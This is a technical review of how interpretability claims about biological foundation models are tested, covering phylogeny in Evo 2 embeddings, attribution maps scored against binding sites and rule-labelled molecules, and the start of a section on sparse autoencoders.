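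The links are based on the idea that angles are reliable for close relatives but not for distant ones, so a chain of short hops should measure a long distance better. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) found a similar advantage in the language model Llama 3.1 8B. For ordered concepts such as the days of the week, distance along a curve through the activations tracked differences in the model's outputs better than straight-line distance did. Goodfire compared its distances with the tree, not with Evo 2's outputs, so a match doesn't show that Evo 2 uses the tree.

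Goodfire then looked for a flat version of the same structure. It trained a linear projection from the 4,096 numbers to ten so that the resulting angles between species matched their distances on the tree. Because the training uses the tree, the projection is a kind of probe and could memorise where the training species belong. Goodfire therefore tested it on about 20% of the species, which it had held out in whole clades (an ancestor and all its descendants).

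### A replication with weaker results

*(Re)Finding A Phylogenetic Manifold In Evo2* (2026) describes an attempt to repeat this work on 2,458 species by participants in ARENA, a training programme for AI safety researchers. They worked for four and a half days with one graphics processor. The table shows their correlations with tree distance beside Goodfire's, both as reported in the replication.

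| Distance between species | Correlation | Goodfire | Replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine distance between embeddings | Spearman | 0.80 | 0.105 |
| Shortest route along the links | Pearson | 0.78 | 0.379 |
| Angle in the ten-dimensional subspace | Pearson | 0.98 | 0.504 |

The replicators conclude that the structure is there but weaker, and the main classes of bacteria did form visible clusters in their subspace. They suspect that the choice of species explains most of the difference from Goodfire's result. Their species came from three files of Evo 2's training data, whereas Goodfire may have picked species evenly from across the tree. In a thinly sampled part of the tree, a species' 27 nearest neighbours may not be close to it, so linking them would create misleading shortcuts. An earlier run with fewer species had looked cleaner. The replicators also had to guess details missing from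 Goodfire's description, such as the settings for training the projection.

The cosine distances involve no links and no training, so neither a poor set of links nor the wrong settings can explain a drop from 0.80 to 0.105, and the cause must lie in the species or the embeddings. The species could matter a lot, because a correlation depends on the range of distances in the sample as well as on the model. The replicators' tree distances clustered around 2 to 2.5, and a sample with more close relatives would probably have given a higher correlation with the same network.

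Their embeddings may also have been noisier. They report taking five stretches per genome, 20,000 letters in total. That is 5% of a 400,000-letter sequence, but most bacterial genomes have several million letters, so covering 5% of one takes dozens of stretches.

The replicators also mention that Goodfire scored its projection on held-out clades, while they scored theirs on the species they had trained it on. Scoring on training data usually improves a result, which makes the gap between 0.504 and 0.98 harder to explain. Because each embedding has more numbers (4,096) than there are species (2,458), a linear projection can in principle place each species at any chosen point in the ten-dimensional space, as long as no embedding is an exact weighted sum of the others. It could fit a tree with shuffled species names just as well. A high score on the training species would therefore have meant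 little, and the low score suggests that the training fell short of the best available fit, so it isn't good evidence that Evo 2 lacks the information.

The replication also found that Evo 2's training data included classification labels, which complicates the usual account that the model worked out the tree from DNA alone. In one stage of training, a label appeared every 131,000 letters and spelled out the organism's classification, starting with its domain and phylum. The replicators kept these labels out of the stretches they tested, since a label would have given away the answer. But Evo 2 had already processed such labels in training, next to DNA from the same organisms, and holding out clades when training the projection doesn't remove that exposure.

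### Evolution or composition

Related species have similar DNA, so Goodfire's article has a section on separating evolutionary relationship from sequence similarity. A commenter in the online discussion of the result agreed that similarity can't be read letter by letter from embeddings averaged over many stretches of DNA, because positions in one genome no longer line up with the same positions in another.

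However, the commenter pointed out that averaging preserves whole-genome properties such as GC content (the share of letters that are G or C) and k-mer composition. Both tend to follow the tree, though neither determines a species' place on it. Goodfire's article also mentions such properties, and the commenter thought this contradicted its main claim. The commenter who had proposed the letter-by-letter example similarly objected that Goodfire's control would rule out that example but not a slightly more sophisticated one.

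Averaging may even favour composition. Suppose the activations at each position depended only on the last *k* letters. Write *h*(*w*) for the activations after the k-mer *w*, and *f*(*w*) for how often *w* occurs in the sampled DNA. Then:

species embedding = Σ *f*(*w*) *h*(*w*)

If each activation depended only on a few consecutive letters, the average embedding would be a weighted sum of k-mer frequencies, whatever the network's weights. Evo 2's activations depend on much more than that, but averaging tends to cancel out anything that varies from place to place in a genome, while the effect of composition remains.

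*Deep Generative Models for Phylogenetic Inference with Complex Evolutionary Processes* (2026) reports the extreme case, found while designing a network to infer trees. Early in training, averaging over more than 1,000 positions gave nearly the same embedding for every species, because the average contained little except the frequencies of the four letters. Those frequencies barely differed between the species in that study, so they gave no help with the tree. Comparing species position by position before averaging solved the problem. Across all bacteria, letter frequencies differ a lot, with GC content ranging from roughly 25% to 75%.

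Longer strings carry more information. Koilakos, Provatas and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating DNA words and their distributions across the tree of life*, analysed k-mer frequencies in more than 225,000 genomes and describe them as a window into genome structure and evolution. Composition therefore partly reflects ancestry, and whether it counts as a confound depends on the claim. The claim that tree distances can be recovered from Evo 2's activations doesn't depend on where the information comes from, but if Evo 2 learned evolutionary relationships, its activations should contain more information about the tree than k-mer counts do.

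To help settle this, a researcher could train the same ten-dimensional projection on the frequencies of 6-mers (strings of six DNA letters) and score it on the same held-out clades. There are 4⁶ = 4,096 possible 6-mers, so this baseline would start from as many numbers as there are in one of these embeddings. If it also reached 0.98, we could learn very little about Evo 2 from the original result. The replication tried neither this baseline nor an Evo 2 with random weights, which would be another useful comparison.

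### What shuffled DNA can show

The best-known evidence that composition shapes Evo 2's embeddings comes from a test of how the model represents reverse complements. DNA has two strands, in which A pairs with T and C pairs with G. Cells read the strands in opposite directions, so GATTC on one strand is GAATC, its reverse complement, on the other. In *The Geometric Alignment Tax*, Raju (2026) ran Evo 2 on a set of sequences and on their reverse complements, built an RDM from each set, and correlated the two RDMs. The correlation was 0.14 for random DNA and 0.88 for DNA from human chromosome 22.

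Raju then tested why real DNA scored so much higher, using 10,000 sequences in each condition, each 1,000 letters long. In one condition, Raju shuffled each real sequence while preserving its count of every two-letter string, which recovered 97% of the gap between random and real DNA. In another, Raju generated artificial sequences that matched the two-letter frequencies of the whole collection but not those of any particular sequence, which recovered only 3%.

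Taking the reverse complement relabels the k-mer counts in the same way for every sequence. For example, the count of AAG becomes the count of CTT. Two sequences with similar composition therefore remain similar, so a network that recorded only k-mer counts could produce almost the same RDM for both strands without having learned that the strands are equivalent. Raju concludes that Evo 2's embeddings work as k-mer histograms and that the model "counts short subsequences".

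The shuffling experiment is convincing about strand symmetry, but that conclusion goes too far. Composition can dominate the distances between embeddings even when the embeddings also contain other information that accounts for little of the variance, as with the easy and hard features that Lampinen and colleagues studied. Raju's second argument has a similar weakness. Raju estimates that embeddings of 8,192 letters contain only 14% more biological information than embeddings of 128 letters, but measures biological information by GC content and two-letter frequencies. This measure can't detect anything else Evo 2 might have learned from the longer sequence.

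In *What DNA Foundation Models Learn Beyond Sequence Composition*, Civale, Bagdanov and Magi (2026) compared a smaller version of Evo 2 with plain 6-mer frequencies on 57 classification tasks, such as recognising stretches of DNA that switch genes on. The 6-mers did better on 52 of them, and adding Evo 2's embedding to the 6-mers lowered the average score. Yet a linear formula based on 6-mer frequencies explained only about 17% of the variation in a typical Evo 2 activation, compared with 75% for another DNA model, HyenaDNA. So Evo 2's embeddings aren't just a linear transformation of 6-mer frequencies, though they could be a nonlinear one.

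The two papers may not conflict. The 17% figure weights every activation equally, whereas distances depend mostly on the activations that vary most. A few highly variable activations could follow composition closely while hundreds of less variable ones don't. The papers also used different sizes of Evo 2, and Civale and colleagues took embeddings from the final layer, which may be a poor choice of layer.

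None of these experiments measured phylogeny. Raju's sequences all came from one human chromosome, so there were no other species to place on a tree. Civale and colleagues describe a shuffle that preserves every 6-mer count exactly, which a proper test would need. The method treats each k-mer as an arrow from its first *k* − 1 letters to its last *k* − 1. The original sequence is a route that follows every arrow once, and any other such route gives a new sequence with the same counts. With two-letter strings, for example, ACAGA can become AGACA, because both contain AC, CA, AG and GA once each.

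Civale and colleagues applied this shuffle to three models, but not to Evo 2. The effect was largest on NTv3, whose average score (1 is perfect) fell by 0.079 even when they retrained the classifier on shuffled DNA. NTv3's embeddings therefore contain useful information about DNA order that 6-mer counts miss.

To test the tree correlation, a researcher would shuffle every stretch of every bacterial genome this way, compute new embeddings, and repeat Goodfire's measurements. If the correlation survived, composition would be enough to produce it. A sharp fall would mean that the match depends on longer patterns, such as which genes a species has. Running the test with strings of two, four and six letters would show how much each length contributes. Much longer strings wouldn't work, because almost every 12-letter string in a 4,000-letter stretch is unique, which leaves hardly anything to rearrange.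 Evo 2 may behave oddly on shuffled DNA, so a researcher would also want to check the result on intact genomes from distant relatives with similar composition.

### Matching distances and rebuilding the tree

The commenter who raised composition also proposed building a tree from the embeddings and comparing it directly with the known evolutionary tree. This test is stricter because the correlation between distances can be very high even when the tree built from the embeddings is mostly wrong.

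Suppose eight species fall into two groups, A to D and E to H. The closest relatives are A and B, C and D, E and F, and G and H. Closest relatives are 2 apart, other species in the same group are 3 apart, and species in different groups are 10 apart. Now suppose a network has the same three distances and gets the groups right, but pairs A with C, B with D, E with G, and F with H. The Pearson correlation between its distances and the true ones is still 0.99, because most of the variation in distance comes from whether two species are in the same group.

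Robinson–Foulds distance exposes the mistake. As *PhyloVAE* (2025) explains, cutting any branch of a tree divides the species into two sets. You list the divisions that each tree's internal branches produce, and count those that appear in one list but not the other. A fully branching tree of *n* species has *n* − 3 internal branches, so:

normalised Robinson–Foulds distance = divisions found in only one tree / 2(*n* − 3)

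The eight-species tree has five internal branches, and only the one between the two groups is right. Four of the five divisions in each tree therefore have no match in the other, which gives 8/10, or 0.8. The measure ignores branch lengths and can also overstate the error, since moving a single species a long way can break many divisions at once. It is best to report it alongside the correlation.

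Ektefaie, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary Reasoning Does Not Arise in Standard Usage of Protein Language Models*, ran this kind of test on the model Phyla and its rivals. They turned distances between embeddings into trees by neighbour joining, a standard method that repeatedly joins two species that are close to each other relative to their distances from all the rest. They compared the results with 1,533 trees from published studies, in a collection called TreeBase, and 9,586 trees of gene families in TreeFam. Lower scores are better:

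| Method | TreeBase | TreeFam |
|---|---|---|
| Standard alignment and tree-building software | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| Phyla | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| Hamming distance | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| ESM2, 650 million parameters | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Evo 2, 7 billion parameters | 0.84 | 0.84 |

Hamming distance is the number of positions at which two sequences differ. Ektefaie and colleagues' statement that existing models fail to beat it is true on TreeBase, but most of the protein models beat it on TreeFam. Evo 2 did worse than Hamming distance on both. Its score of 0.84 means it recovered roughly 16% of the branches.

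This doesn't directly contradict Goodfire's result, because the benchmark consists of single protein families, while Evo 2 was trained on DNA and Goodfire averaged over large parts of whole genomes. Another of the benchmark's tests is closer to Goodfire's, because it uses GTDB. Ektefaie and colleagues averaged each model's embeddings of the 120 marker proteins, then used an algorithm to sort 500 organisms from 50 taxonomic groups into 50 clusters. Over five samples, Evo 2's clusters scored 0.82 for purity when the groups were species and 0.58 when they were classes, a much broader category. A perfect score is 1, and random clusters of equal size would score about 0.44. On this test, Evo 2 did well with close relatives but only modestly with the deeper structure of the tree.

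Goodfire also trained its projection on the tree, whereas the benchmark mostly used the raw distances between embeddings. Ektefaie and colleagues also added a small trained network to ESM2, but results showed no real improvement on TreeBase and got worse on TreeFam. A similar result for Evo 2 on whole genomes would be surprising after a held-out correlation of 0.98, but that correlation alone is not enough to judge the quality of the tree.

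### Models that compare sequences directly

Some protein models, such as MSA Transformer, read related sequences side by side. The input is a multiple sequence alignment, in which biologists have lined up versions of a protein from many species so that corresponding positions share a column. The model's attention heads relate one species' sequence to another's. *Multiple versus pairwise sequence alignments for protein phylogenetics using foundation models*, by Alibutud and Kumar, reports that Lupo and colleagues found in 2022 that many of these heads track Hamming distance closely. A simple linear formula could predict the distances from the attention, even for protein families it hadn't been fitted to.

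This result is useful for calibration because it identifies a specific quantity behind the apparent knowledge of evolution. A network that compares aligned sequences can track how often they differ, and that frequency follows the tree fairly well even if the network does not represent ancestors or branches.

Alibutud and Kumar tested how accurately attention recovers the evolutionary tree. For 20 proteins from a human, a macaque, a rat and an opossum, 58% of MSA Transformer's heads grouped the human with the macaque. Guessing would give 33%, since there are three ways to pair up four species. For humans, chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans, which are much harder to separate, the figure was 36%, barely better than guessing. A version of ESM-2, which reads one sequence at a time, did better on both, with 88% and 57%.

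On a larger tree of 34 mammals, combining all the heads and proteins recovered 61% of the clades with MSA Transformer and 74% with ESM-2. Using only the best layer of ESM-2 recovered 77%, and using plain differences between the sequences recovered 84%.

ESM-2's success may owe a lot to how the tree was built from its attention. Alibutud and Kumar aligned each pair of sequences before comparing the attention, and their distance formula includes the share of positions that line up without gaps, so some information about the tree came from outside the network. The tree was also most accurate in the first layer and tended to get worse in later ones, as you would expect if the attention mostly reflected the raw sequence. Testing a version of ESM-2 with random weights would be a good check, and that version might do surprisingly well.

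### Related species as repeated observations

Shared ancestry also makes it hard to say how much data a result rests on. The replication's 2,458 species form about three million pairs, but the pairs aren't independent, and neither are the species. *Phylogenies and biological foundation models* (Avasthi, Bell and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with an example based on a 1985 paper by the biologist Joseph Felsenstein. If 200 species descend from two ancestors, each with 100 identical descendants, a researcher who measures all 200 has only two independent observations.

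Real cases are less extreme, but the problem is common. Avasthi and colleagues estimated that the effective number of sequences in vertebrate protein families averaged 41% of the actual number. They also found that Evo 2 assigns higher probabilities to older human genes, perhaps because the training data contains copies from more species. If so, its embeddings may be more accurate for some parts of the tree than for others.

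This is why it matters that Goodfire held out whole clades. If it had held out species at random, most would have had a close relative in the training set, and the projection could have placed each one next to its relative without learning anything general. Holding out clades makes the test harder, but there are still far fewer than 2,400 large, separate clades, so a result that depends on the deepest branches of the bacterial tree may rest on a few dozen observations.

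Shared ancestry also means that a significant Mantel test result would show only that Evo 2's embeddings reflect something bacteria inherit, which was not in doubt.

### How far to trust the reference tree

All these tests treat the reference tree as the truth, but biologists inferred it from sequences too. *Tree Thinking in the Genomic Era* (2025) describes a species tree as a statistical abstraction, a kind of consensus of individual gene trees. Those trees can differ, particularly in bacteria, which sometimes pick up genes from unrelated species. GTDB's tree summarises the history of 120 proteins, and much of the rest of a genome may have a different history. An embedding that averages over the whole genome could therefore differ from GTDB's tree and still summarise the DNA accurately.

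The opposite error, where the agreement between the network and the reference looks better than it should, is more worrying for calibration. Tree-building methods can wrongly group species whose sequences have similar composition. If Evo 2's embeddings also reflect composition, they will contain some of the same errors as the reference. Building the GTDB tree from proteins instead of DNA reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because GC content also affects which amino acids a species' proteins contain.

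Disagreements with a reference tree are hard to interpret, as a case from Ektefaie and colleagues shows. Phyla placed one member of the Lokiarchaeota, a group of archaea, among the bacteria and another among the archaea. The one placed among the archaea lacks the ribosomal protein S3, which the other has. Ektefaie and colleagues suggest that the split may reflect a biologically meaningful relationship, and they connect it to the organisms' environments. It's also possible that the missing protein in the input caused Phyla to misplace one of them. The reference tree can't be used to decide between these explanations, because the question is whether Phyla or the reference is right.

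Simulation avoids the problem because the researcher chooses the tree. *Learning Deep Phylogeny Through Epistasis-Aware Geometry* (2026) simulated proteins evolving along known branches, accepting or rejecting each mutation according to how well it fitted with the rest of the protein. It then built trees from two models' embeddings and compared them with the true tree. But simulated sequences follow the simulator's rules, which leave out much of real evolution.

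Biologists also know a few real evolutionary trees with certainty because they produced them in the laboratory. Hillis and colleagues (1992) grew the virus T7 with a chemical that causes mutations, split the population at chosen times, and kept samples of the ancestors. They then gave data from the final viruses to five tree-building methods. All five recovered the correct branching order, though they differed on branch lengths. This result supports the methods, but the tree was small and designed to be clear, so the result doesn't show how accurate GTDB is on branches that are billions of years old.

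The T7 tree would be a hard test for Evo 2. Viruses bred for a short time in a laboratory differ by relatively few mutations, and Raju found that changing one letter in a human gene moved Evo 2's embedding by a cosine distance of only about one in a million. Averaging over long stretches of DNA would make such small differences even harder to detect. A more practical test might simulate the evolution of a real bacterial genome along a chosen tree, with mutations that keep the k-mer counts nearly the same in every descendant. A tool that still recovered the tree from Evo 2's activations would have to be using information other than k-mer counts.

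## Attribution maps tested on binding sites and molecules

A tool is much easier to check against the places where transcription factors attach to DNA than against an evolutionary tree. Transcription factors are proteins that help switch genes on or off, and each attaches most readily to a short pattern of DNA letters, called its motif. Experiments show roughly where a factor has attached, and finding the motif within that region narrows it down to a binding site of perhaps 6 to 20 letters. If a model has learned to predict binding from these sites, an attribution method should give its highest scores to the letters in them.

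### How five methods score a letter

In silico mutagenesis (ISM) replaces one letter of a sequence with each of the other three, reruns the model each time and records how much the prediction changes. Doing this at every position is called saturation mutagenesis, and a sequence of 500 letters takes 1,500 runs.

ISM can miss letters that back each other up. Suppose a sequence contains two copies of a motif, and either copy is enough for a confident prediction. Let *x*₁ and *x*₂ be 1 if a copy is intact and 0 if it is missing. The prediction is then:

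*F* = min(1, *x*₁ + *x*₂)

When ISM breaks one copy, the other keeps the prediction at 1. Both copies therefore score zero, even though the prediction depends entirely on them.

Integrated gradients starts from a blank baseline *x′*, usually all zeros, and fades in the real input *x* step by step. At each step it measures the gradient, which is how much the prediction would change with a tiny change in each input. The score for input *i* is:

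IG*ᵢ* = (*xᵢ* − *x′ᵢ*) × ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*x′* + α(*x* − *x′*)) / ∂*xᵢ* dα

In the example, each copy has a gradient of 1 until the input is half faded in and the sum reaches 1. After that the gradient is 0, so each copy scores 0.5. The scores always add up to the difference between the model's predictions for the real input and the baseline. But a half-faded letter isn't DNA, so the method depends on how the model responds to inputs unlike anything in its training data.

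DeepLIFT also compares the input with a reference, but skips the intermediate steps. For each unit in the network, it divides the change in the unit's output by the change in its input, and uses these ratios to pass credit back to the letters. Here the sum goes from 0 to 2 and the prediction from 0 to 1, so the ratio is 0.5 and each copy again scores 0.5.

LIME hides random sets of letters, records the predictions, and fits a simple formula that predicts the output from which letters are present. Each letter's weight in the formula is its score. If the four combinations of hidden and visible copies count equally, each of the two copies scores 0.5. LIME usually counts versions close to the original more heavily, which would pull the score down towards ISM's zero.

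The categorical Jacobian is for models that predict DNA letters. It changes the letter at one position and measures how the model's predicted probabilities shift at all the other positions. This gives a table of dependencies between positions, which a researcher can average into one score per letter. That score measures how closely a letter is tied to other letters, not how much it contributes to a prediction about binding.

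So the methods can give different results that are all correct. In the example, losing one copy would change nothing, and the two copies also share the credit equally.

### Five transcription factors

Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, tested all five methods on three DNA models, DNABERT-2, HyenaDNA and NTv3. They fine-tuned the models to distinguish sequences that a transcription factor binds from those it doesn't, using about 289,000 training sequences and keeping chromosome 9 for testing. The known binding sites came from the UniBind database.

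The five transcription factors were chosen to make the test easy or hard in different ways. CTCF and MAX were meant to be easy, with long, clear motifs, though MAX is an odd choice because the core of its motif, CACGTG, has only six letters. GATA1 has a short motif and tests precision. SP1 binds in regions rich in G and C, and TBP in regions rich in A and T, so a model might predict their binding from the overall composition of the DNA.

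Zhou and colleagues measured accuracy by taking the highest-scoring window as long as the motif and calculating how much of the known site it covered. These results are for NTv3, the most accurate of the three models. The share of sequences with a known site is calculated from the paper's counts and includes unbound sequences.

| Factor | Model accuracy | Sequences with a known site | Overlap with the site (0 to 1) |
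|---|---|---|---|
| CTCF | 95% | 41% | Median above 0.5 |
| GATA1 | 94% | 35% | Medians mostly 0.2 to 0.4 |
| MAX | 89% | 26% | Medians mostly 0.2 to 0.4 |
| SP1 | 87% | 11% | Mostly near 0 |
| TBP | 85% | 5% | Mostly near 0 |

The methods also disagreed with each other. The highest rank correlation between any two, averaged over models and factors, was 0.37, for ISM and LIME. The correlation between integrated gradients and the categorical Jacobian was −0.02. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that the methods are unreliable. But most letters in a sequence have little to do with binding, and two methods could rank those letters differently while agreeing on the binding site.

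Their other measure of agreement avoids this problem by comparing only each method's top 20 letters. The highest score for any pair of methods was 0.49, for DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, which the paper describes as agreement on fewer than half of the most important positions. But the measure divides the number of shared letters by the number that appear in either list, so a score of 0.49 means the two lists share about 13 of their 20 letters, which is more than half.

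Two further tests compared the scores with the models' own behaviour. In the deletion test, Zhou and colleagues masked letters one after another, starting with the highest-scoring, and tracked the predicted probability of binding. If a method has found the letters that matter, the probability should fall quickly. The insertion test starts with everything masked and restores the highest-scoring letters first, so the probability should rise quickly.

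For CTCF, ISM produced the steepest fall in probability during deletion, followed by LIME and integrated gradients. Across most factors, integrated gradients did best on both tests, although its results varied a lot between sequences. For SP1 and TBP, the average probability during deletion stayed close to 1 regardless of which method was used to choose the letters.

### What went wrong with SP1 and TBP

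An explanation is plausible if it matches what an expert would expect, and faithful if it matches what the model does. Overlap with known sites measures plausibility. The near-zero scores for SP1 and TBP could mean that the methods missed the sites, or that the models predict binding from something else and the methods correctly highlight it.

The models could have relied on features other than the binding sites. Zhou and colleagues matched the unbound sequences to the bound ones by chromosome and length but don't mention matching them by composition, so GC content alone might have been enough for a model to do fairly well on SP1. The sites may also have been of limited help because, assuming half of the sequences are bound, UniBind lists a site in only about 23% of the bound sequences for SP1 and 11% for TBP. To recognise the rest, a model would need other features, or sites that the database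 lacks.

The deletion test is relevant here because it measures faithfulness. Masking the letters that a method ranked highest barely changed the predictions for SP1 and TBP, so Zhou and colleagues conclude that no method reliably identified what drove the predictions. This evidence against the methods is weaker than it looks. If a model relies on overall composition, hundreds of letters each contribute a little, and masking a few dozen has little effect even if every score is right. Scores for single letters describe such a model poorly. The highest-scoring window would be more or less arbitrary, which would also explain the lack of overlap with the sites.

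Two simple experiments would help to settle it. The first is to mask letters in a random order, as the paper's own guidelines recommend. If the probability fell just as slowly, the deletion test couldn't distinguish a good method from a bad one on these factors. The second is to mask only the known site. If the prediction dropped, the model was using the site and the methods missed it. If it didn't, the model could do without the site, and low overlap would be no evidence against the methods. Zhou and colleagues don't report either result.

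Most researchers who use these methods never run tests like this. Zhou and colleagues also surveyed 3,575 papers on interpretable machine learning in genomics, published between 2010 and 2025, and found that 86% used a single method. Nearly half checked its output by eye, most showed between one and three successful examples, and fewer than 3% tested the explanations with laboratory experiments. A method that usually fails can still produce a few good examples, so they are weak evidence of how often it is right. A language model extracted the survey figures, but one of the researchers checked 100 papers by hand and agreed with it 98% of the time.

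### Molecules labelled by rule

Chemists can avoid incomplete ground truth by labeling real molecules according to a rule they choose, such as whether a molecule contains a certain fragment. The labels and the list of atoms that determine them are then correct by definition. A model trained on these labels might still have learned a different rule that usually gives the same answer.

McCloskey, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry*, showed how often that happens. They made 16 rules from ten common molecular fragments, such as "contains a fluoride and a carbonyl", and labeled molecules that matched a rule as if they bound to a protein. They balanced the data so that every combination of the fragments in a rule was equally common. Two kinds of network predicted the labels almost perfectly on molecules they hadn't seen.

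They then applied integrated gradients and measured how well its scores identified the right atoms. They used AUROC, the probability that a random atom from the relevant fragments scores higher than a random atom from the rest of the molecule. Guessing gives 0.5. For the rule "contains naphthalene", the AUROC was 1.0 for both networks. For "contains a primary amine, an ether and a phenyl ring", it was 0.70 and 0.60.

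McCloskey and colleagues tested whether the networks or the method was at fault by altering atoms that had high scores but shouldn't have mattered. In one molecule, they changed such atoms in a ring and moved the amine one carbon further away. The molecule still satisfied the rule, but the predicted probability of binding fell from 0.97 to 0.20. They found at least one such molecule for every rule where the attribution scores were low. The networks had therefore learned something other than the rule, and integrated gradients had helped reveal this.

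In a more realistic case, McCloskey and colleagues used molecules that researchers use to test predictions of binding to ADRB2, a protein that many asthma drugs act on. They labelled the molecules by a plausible rule, whether they contained a benzene ring joined by a two-carbon chain to a charged amine. The network made perfect predictions on held-out molecules, but its attribution score was 0.11, far worse than guessing. The attribution method consistently highlighted only the charged amine. The network still gave a predicted probability of 0.995 to a molecule altered to break the rule.

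*Attribution Methods Reveal Flaws in Fingerprint-Based Virtual Screening* (2020) found the same combination of accurate predictions and poor attribution in simpler models, including random forests, and used the misplaced scores to construct molecules that the models predicted incorrectly. In the same year, Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues published a benchmark for graph networks, which treat atoms as points and bonds as the links between them. *Improving Molecular Graph Neural Network Explainability with Orthonormalization and Induced Sparsity* (2021) describes two of the benchmark's tasks as finding fragments and the third as predicting a number. That number was Crippen logP, an estimate of how readily a molecule dissolves in oil rather than water. The estimate is a sum of contributions from individual atoms, so every atom has a correct score. One family of attribution methods that worked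 on the other tasks did poorly on this one.

### B-XAIC

A larger benchmark, *B-XAIC Dataset* (Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk, 2025), uses 50,000 molecules and seven rules. Three rules test for boron, phosphorus and any halogen, one for each. Another counts rings, and a fifth detects large ones. The last two look for indole, which is a pair of fused rings, and for PAINS, a list of 480 patterns that tend to cause false alarms in drug screening.

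The benchmark scores molecules that contain the pattern by AUROC, as above. In molecules without it, no atom should stand out, so the second score is the share of these molecules in which a method gives no atom an unusually high or low score. These are averages over the seven tasks for one type of graph network, called GIN:

| Method | Picks out the right atoms | No atom stands out when the pattern is absent |
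|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| Saliency (the plain gradient) | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.85 | 0.39 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| PGMExplainer | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| SubgraphX | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| The same score for every atom | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Methods that are good at finding a pattern therefore tend to highlight something even when the pattern is absent. Integrated gradients would probably produce many false alarms if used as a detector.

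Proszewska and colleagues blame the methods rather than the networks, and they have good evidence for the simple rules. They replaced the relevant atoms with carbon and checked whether the network still detected the pattern. Its F1 score, which combines missed patterns and false alarms, fell from nearly 100% to below 1% for boron, phosphorus and halogens, and to 9% for indole. But eight of indole's nine ring atoms are already carbon, so the test changes only the nitrogen. The network might rely little on the other eight, in which case a faithful method would score worse for giving them little weight.

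The evidence for PAINS is weaker, because the network still scored 40% after the substitution. Proszewska and colleagues also calculated exact Shapley values for some small molecules. An atom's Shapley value is the change in the prediction when that atom is added, averaged over every possible order of adding the atoms. Most methods can only estimate this by sampling, so an exact calculation removes one source of error. The exact values matched the right atoms almost perfectly for boron, phosphorus, halogens and indole, but the average score was only 0.77 for PAINS, and one molecule scored 0.10. The PAINS network probably relies partly on atoms outside the official patterns.

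It isn't clear that the network learned much of the rule for large rings. Its weighted F1 score is 93%, but a network that always predicted "no" would score 91.6%, because only 5.7% of the molecules contain such a ring.

Results also differ between research teams. Musiał, Zieliński and Danel (2025) ran several of the same methods on B-XAIC, also with GIN networks, in *Fragment-Wise Interpretability in Graph Neural Networks via Molecule Decomposition and Contribution Analysis*. Integrated gradients scored 0.34 on large rings, compared with 0.67 in the benchmark's own results. A score so far below chance suggests that the two teams may have treated negative attributions differently, though their networks also came from different training runs.

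Musiał and colleagues tested SEAL, a network that splits a molecule into fragments, gives each one a number and adds these up to make its prediction, so the explanation is part of the calculation. SEAL scored 0.98 on counting rings, where the best of the other methods got 0.69, and 0.96 against 0.87 on indole. It did worse on boron, with 0.88 against 1.00, because boron often sits inside a larger fragment that SEAL can't divide. The scores aren't directly comparable, since the other methods were explaining a different network.

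### Networks built by hand

In *WOMBAT*, Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) set all the weights themselves, so there was no doubt about what the networks computed. They built 14 graph networks, each of which detects one molecular fragment, and tested each on molecules with the fragment and on more than five million without it. The networks made no mistakes. An attribution method is wrong if it highlights an atom that the network doesn't need.

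They gave each network two possible final steps that lead to the same yes-or-no answers. One lets the output grow with the strength of the match, and the other caps it at 1. The average AUROC over the 14 networks was:

| Method | Uncapped output | Capped output |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.971 | 0.999 |
| Saliency | 0.972 | 0.500 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.987 | 0.989 |
| SubgraphX | 0.899 | 0.894 |
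| GNNExplainer | 0.534 | 0.536 |
| PGExplainer | 0.536 | 0.536 |

Saliency went from excellent to useless even though the network's decisions stayed the same. As in the two-motif example, once the output has reached its cap, a tiny change to any part of the input makes no difference, so the gradient is zero. Integrated gradients avoids this problem because it also measures the gradient at points before the output reaches its cap.

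That route causes errors of its own. For one fragment, integrated gradients failed to rank all the relevant atoms above the others in about 15% of molecules. For another, it scored an irrelevant carbon above atoms that belonged to the fragment. The carbon had no effect on the final prediction, but it affected the output when the whole molecule was only partly faded in. Matuszek and colleagues then deliberately made the problem much worse by adding four layers that only pass signals along. The new network made the same decisions as the original, but the share of molecules with a perfect ranking fell from 100% to 7.6%.

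Matuszek and colleagues warn against using the benchmark to rank methods, because nobody knows how common these failures are in trained networks. Their design is also unusual, so they built another network from a standard type of layer to detect molecules containing both a fluorine and a carbonyl group. It classified a million molecules without an error, but every attribution method did badly on it. Integrated gradients scored 0.71 and never produced a perfect ranking.

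The baseline caused part of the trouble. This network represents oxygen as a row of zeros, the same as a blank atom, so fading in the oxygen of a carbonyl group changes nothing. The oxygen therefore gets a score of zero, although the network needs an atom in that position. Even when researchers know every weight, the correct score for an atom depends on what they count as removing it.

McCloskey and colleagues had used nearly the same rule, "fluoride and carbonyl", and integrated gradients scored 0.77 and 0.61 on their two trained networks. The scores aren't strictly comparable, because the networks and scoring details differ. But a network known to follow the rule got 0.71, so scores like these aren't enough to conclude that a network has learned the wrong rule, and the evidence for that came from the altered molecules.

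## Sparse autoencoder features tested on biological databases and fluid flow

An attribution method explains one prediction at a time, and a researcher can compare its output directly with a known binding site or molecular fragment. An SAE produces thousands of unnamed features, which the researcher has to match to known concepts before scoring them. The results depend heavily on how strict the matching is.

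### Training an SAE

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, trained SAEs on every layer of Geneformer, which computes 1,152 activations for each gene in a cell. Write *x* for one such list of activations and *μ* for the average list. The encoder turns *x* into 4,608 feature strengths, keeps the 32 largest and sets the rest to zero. The decoder then adds up the features' directions, each multiplied by its strength:

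*h* = *W*(*x* − *μ*) + *b*

*z* = *h* with all but its 32 largest entries set to zero

*x̂* = *Dz* + *μ*

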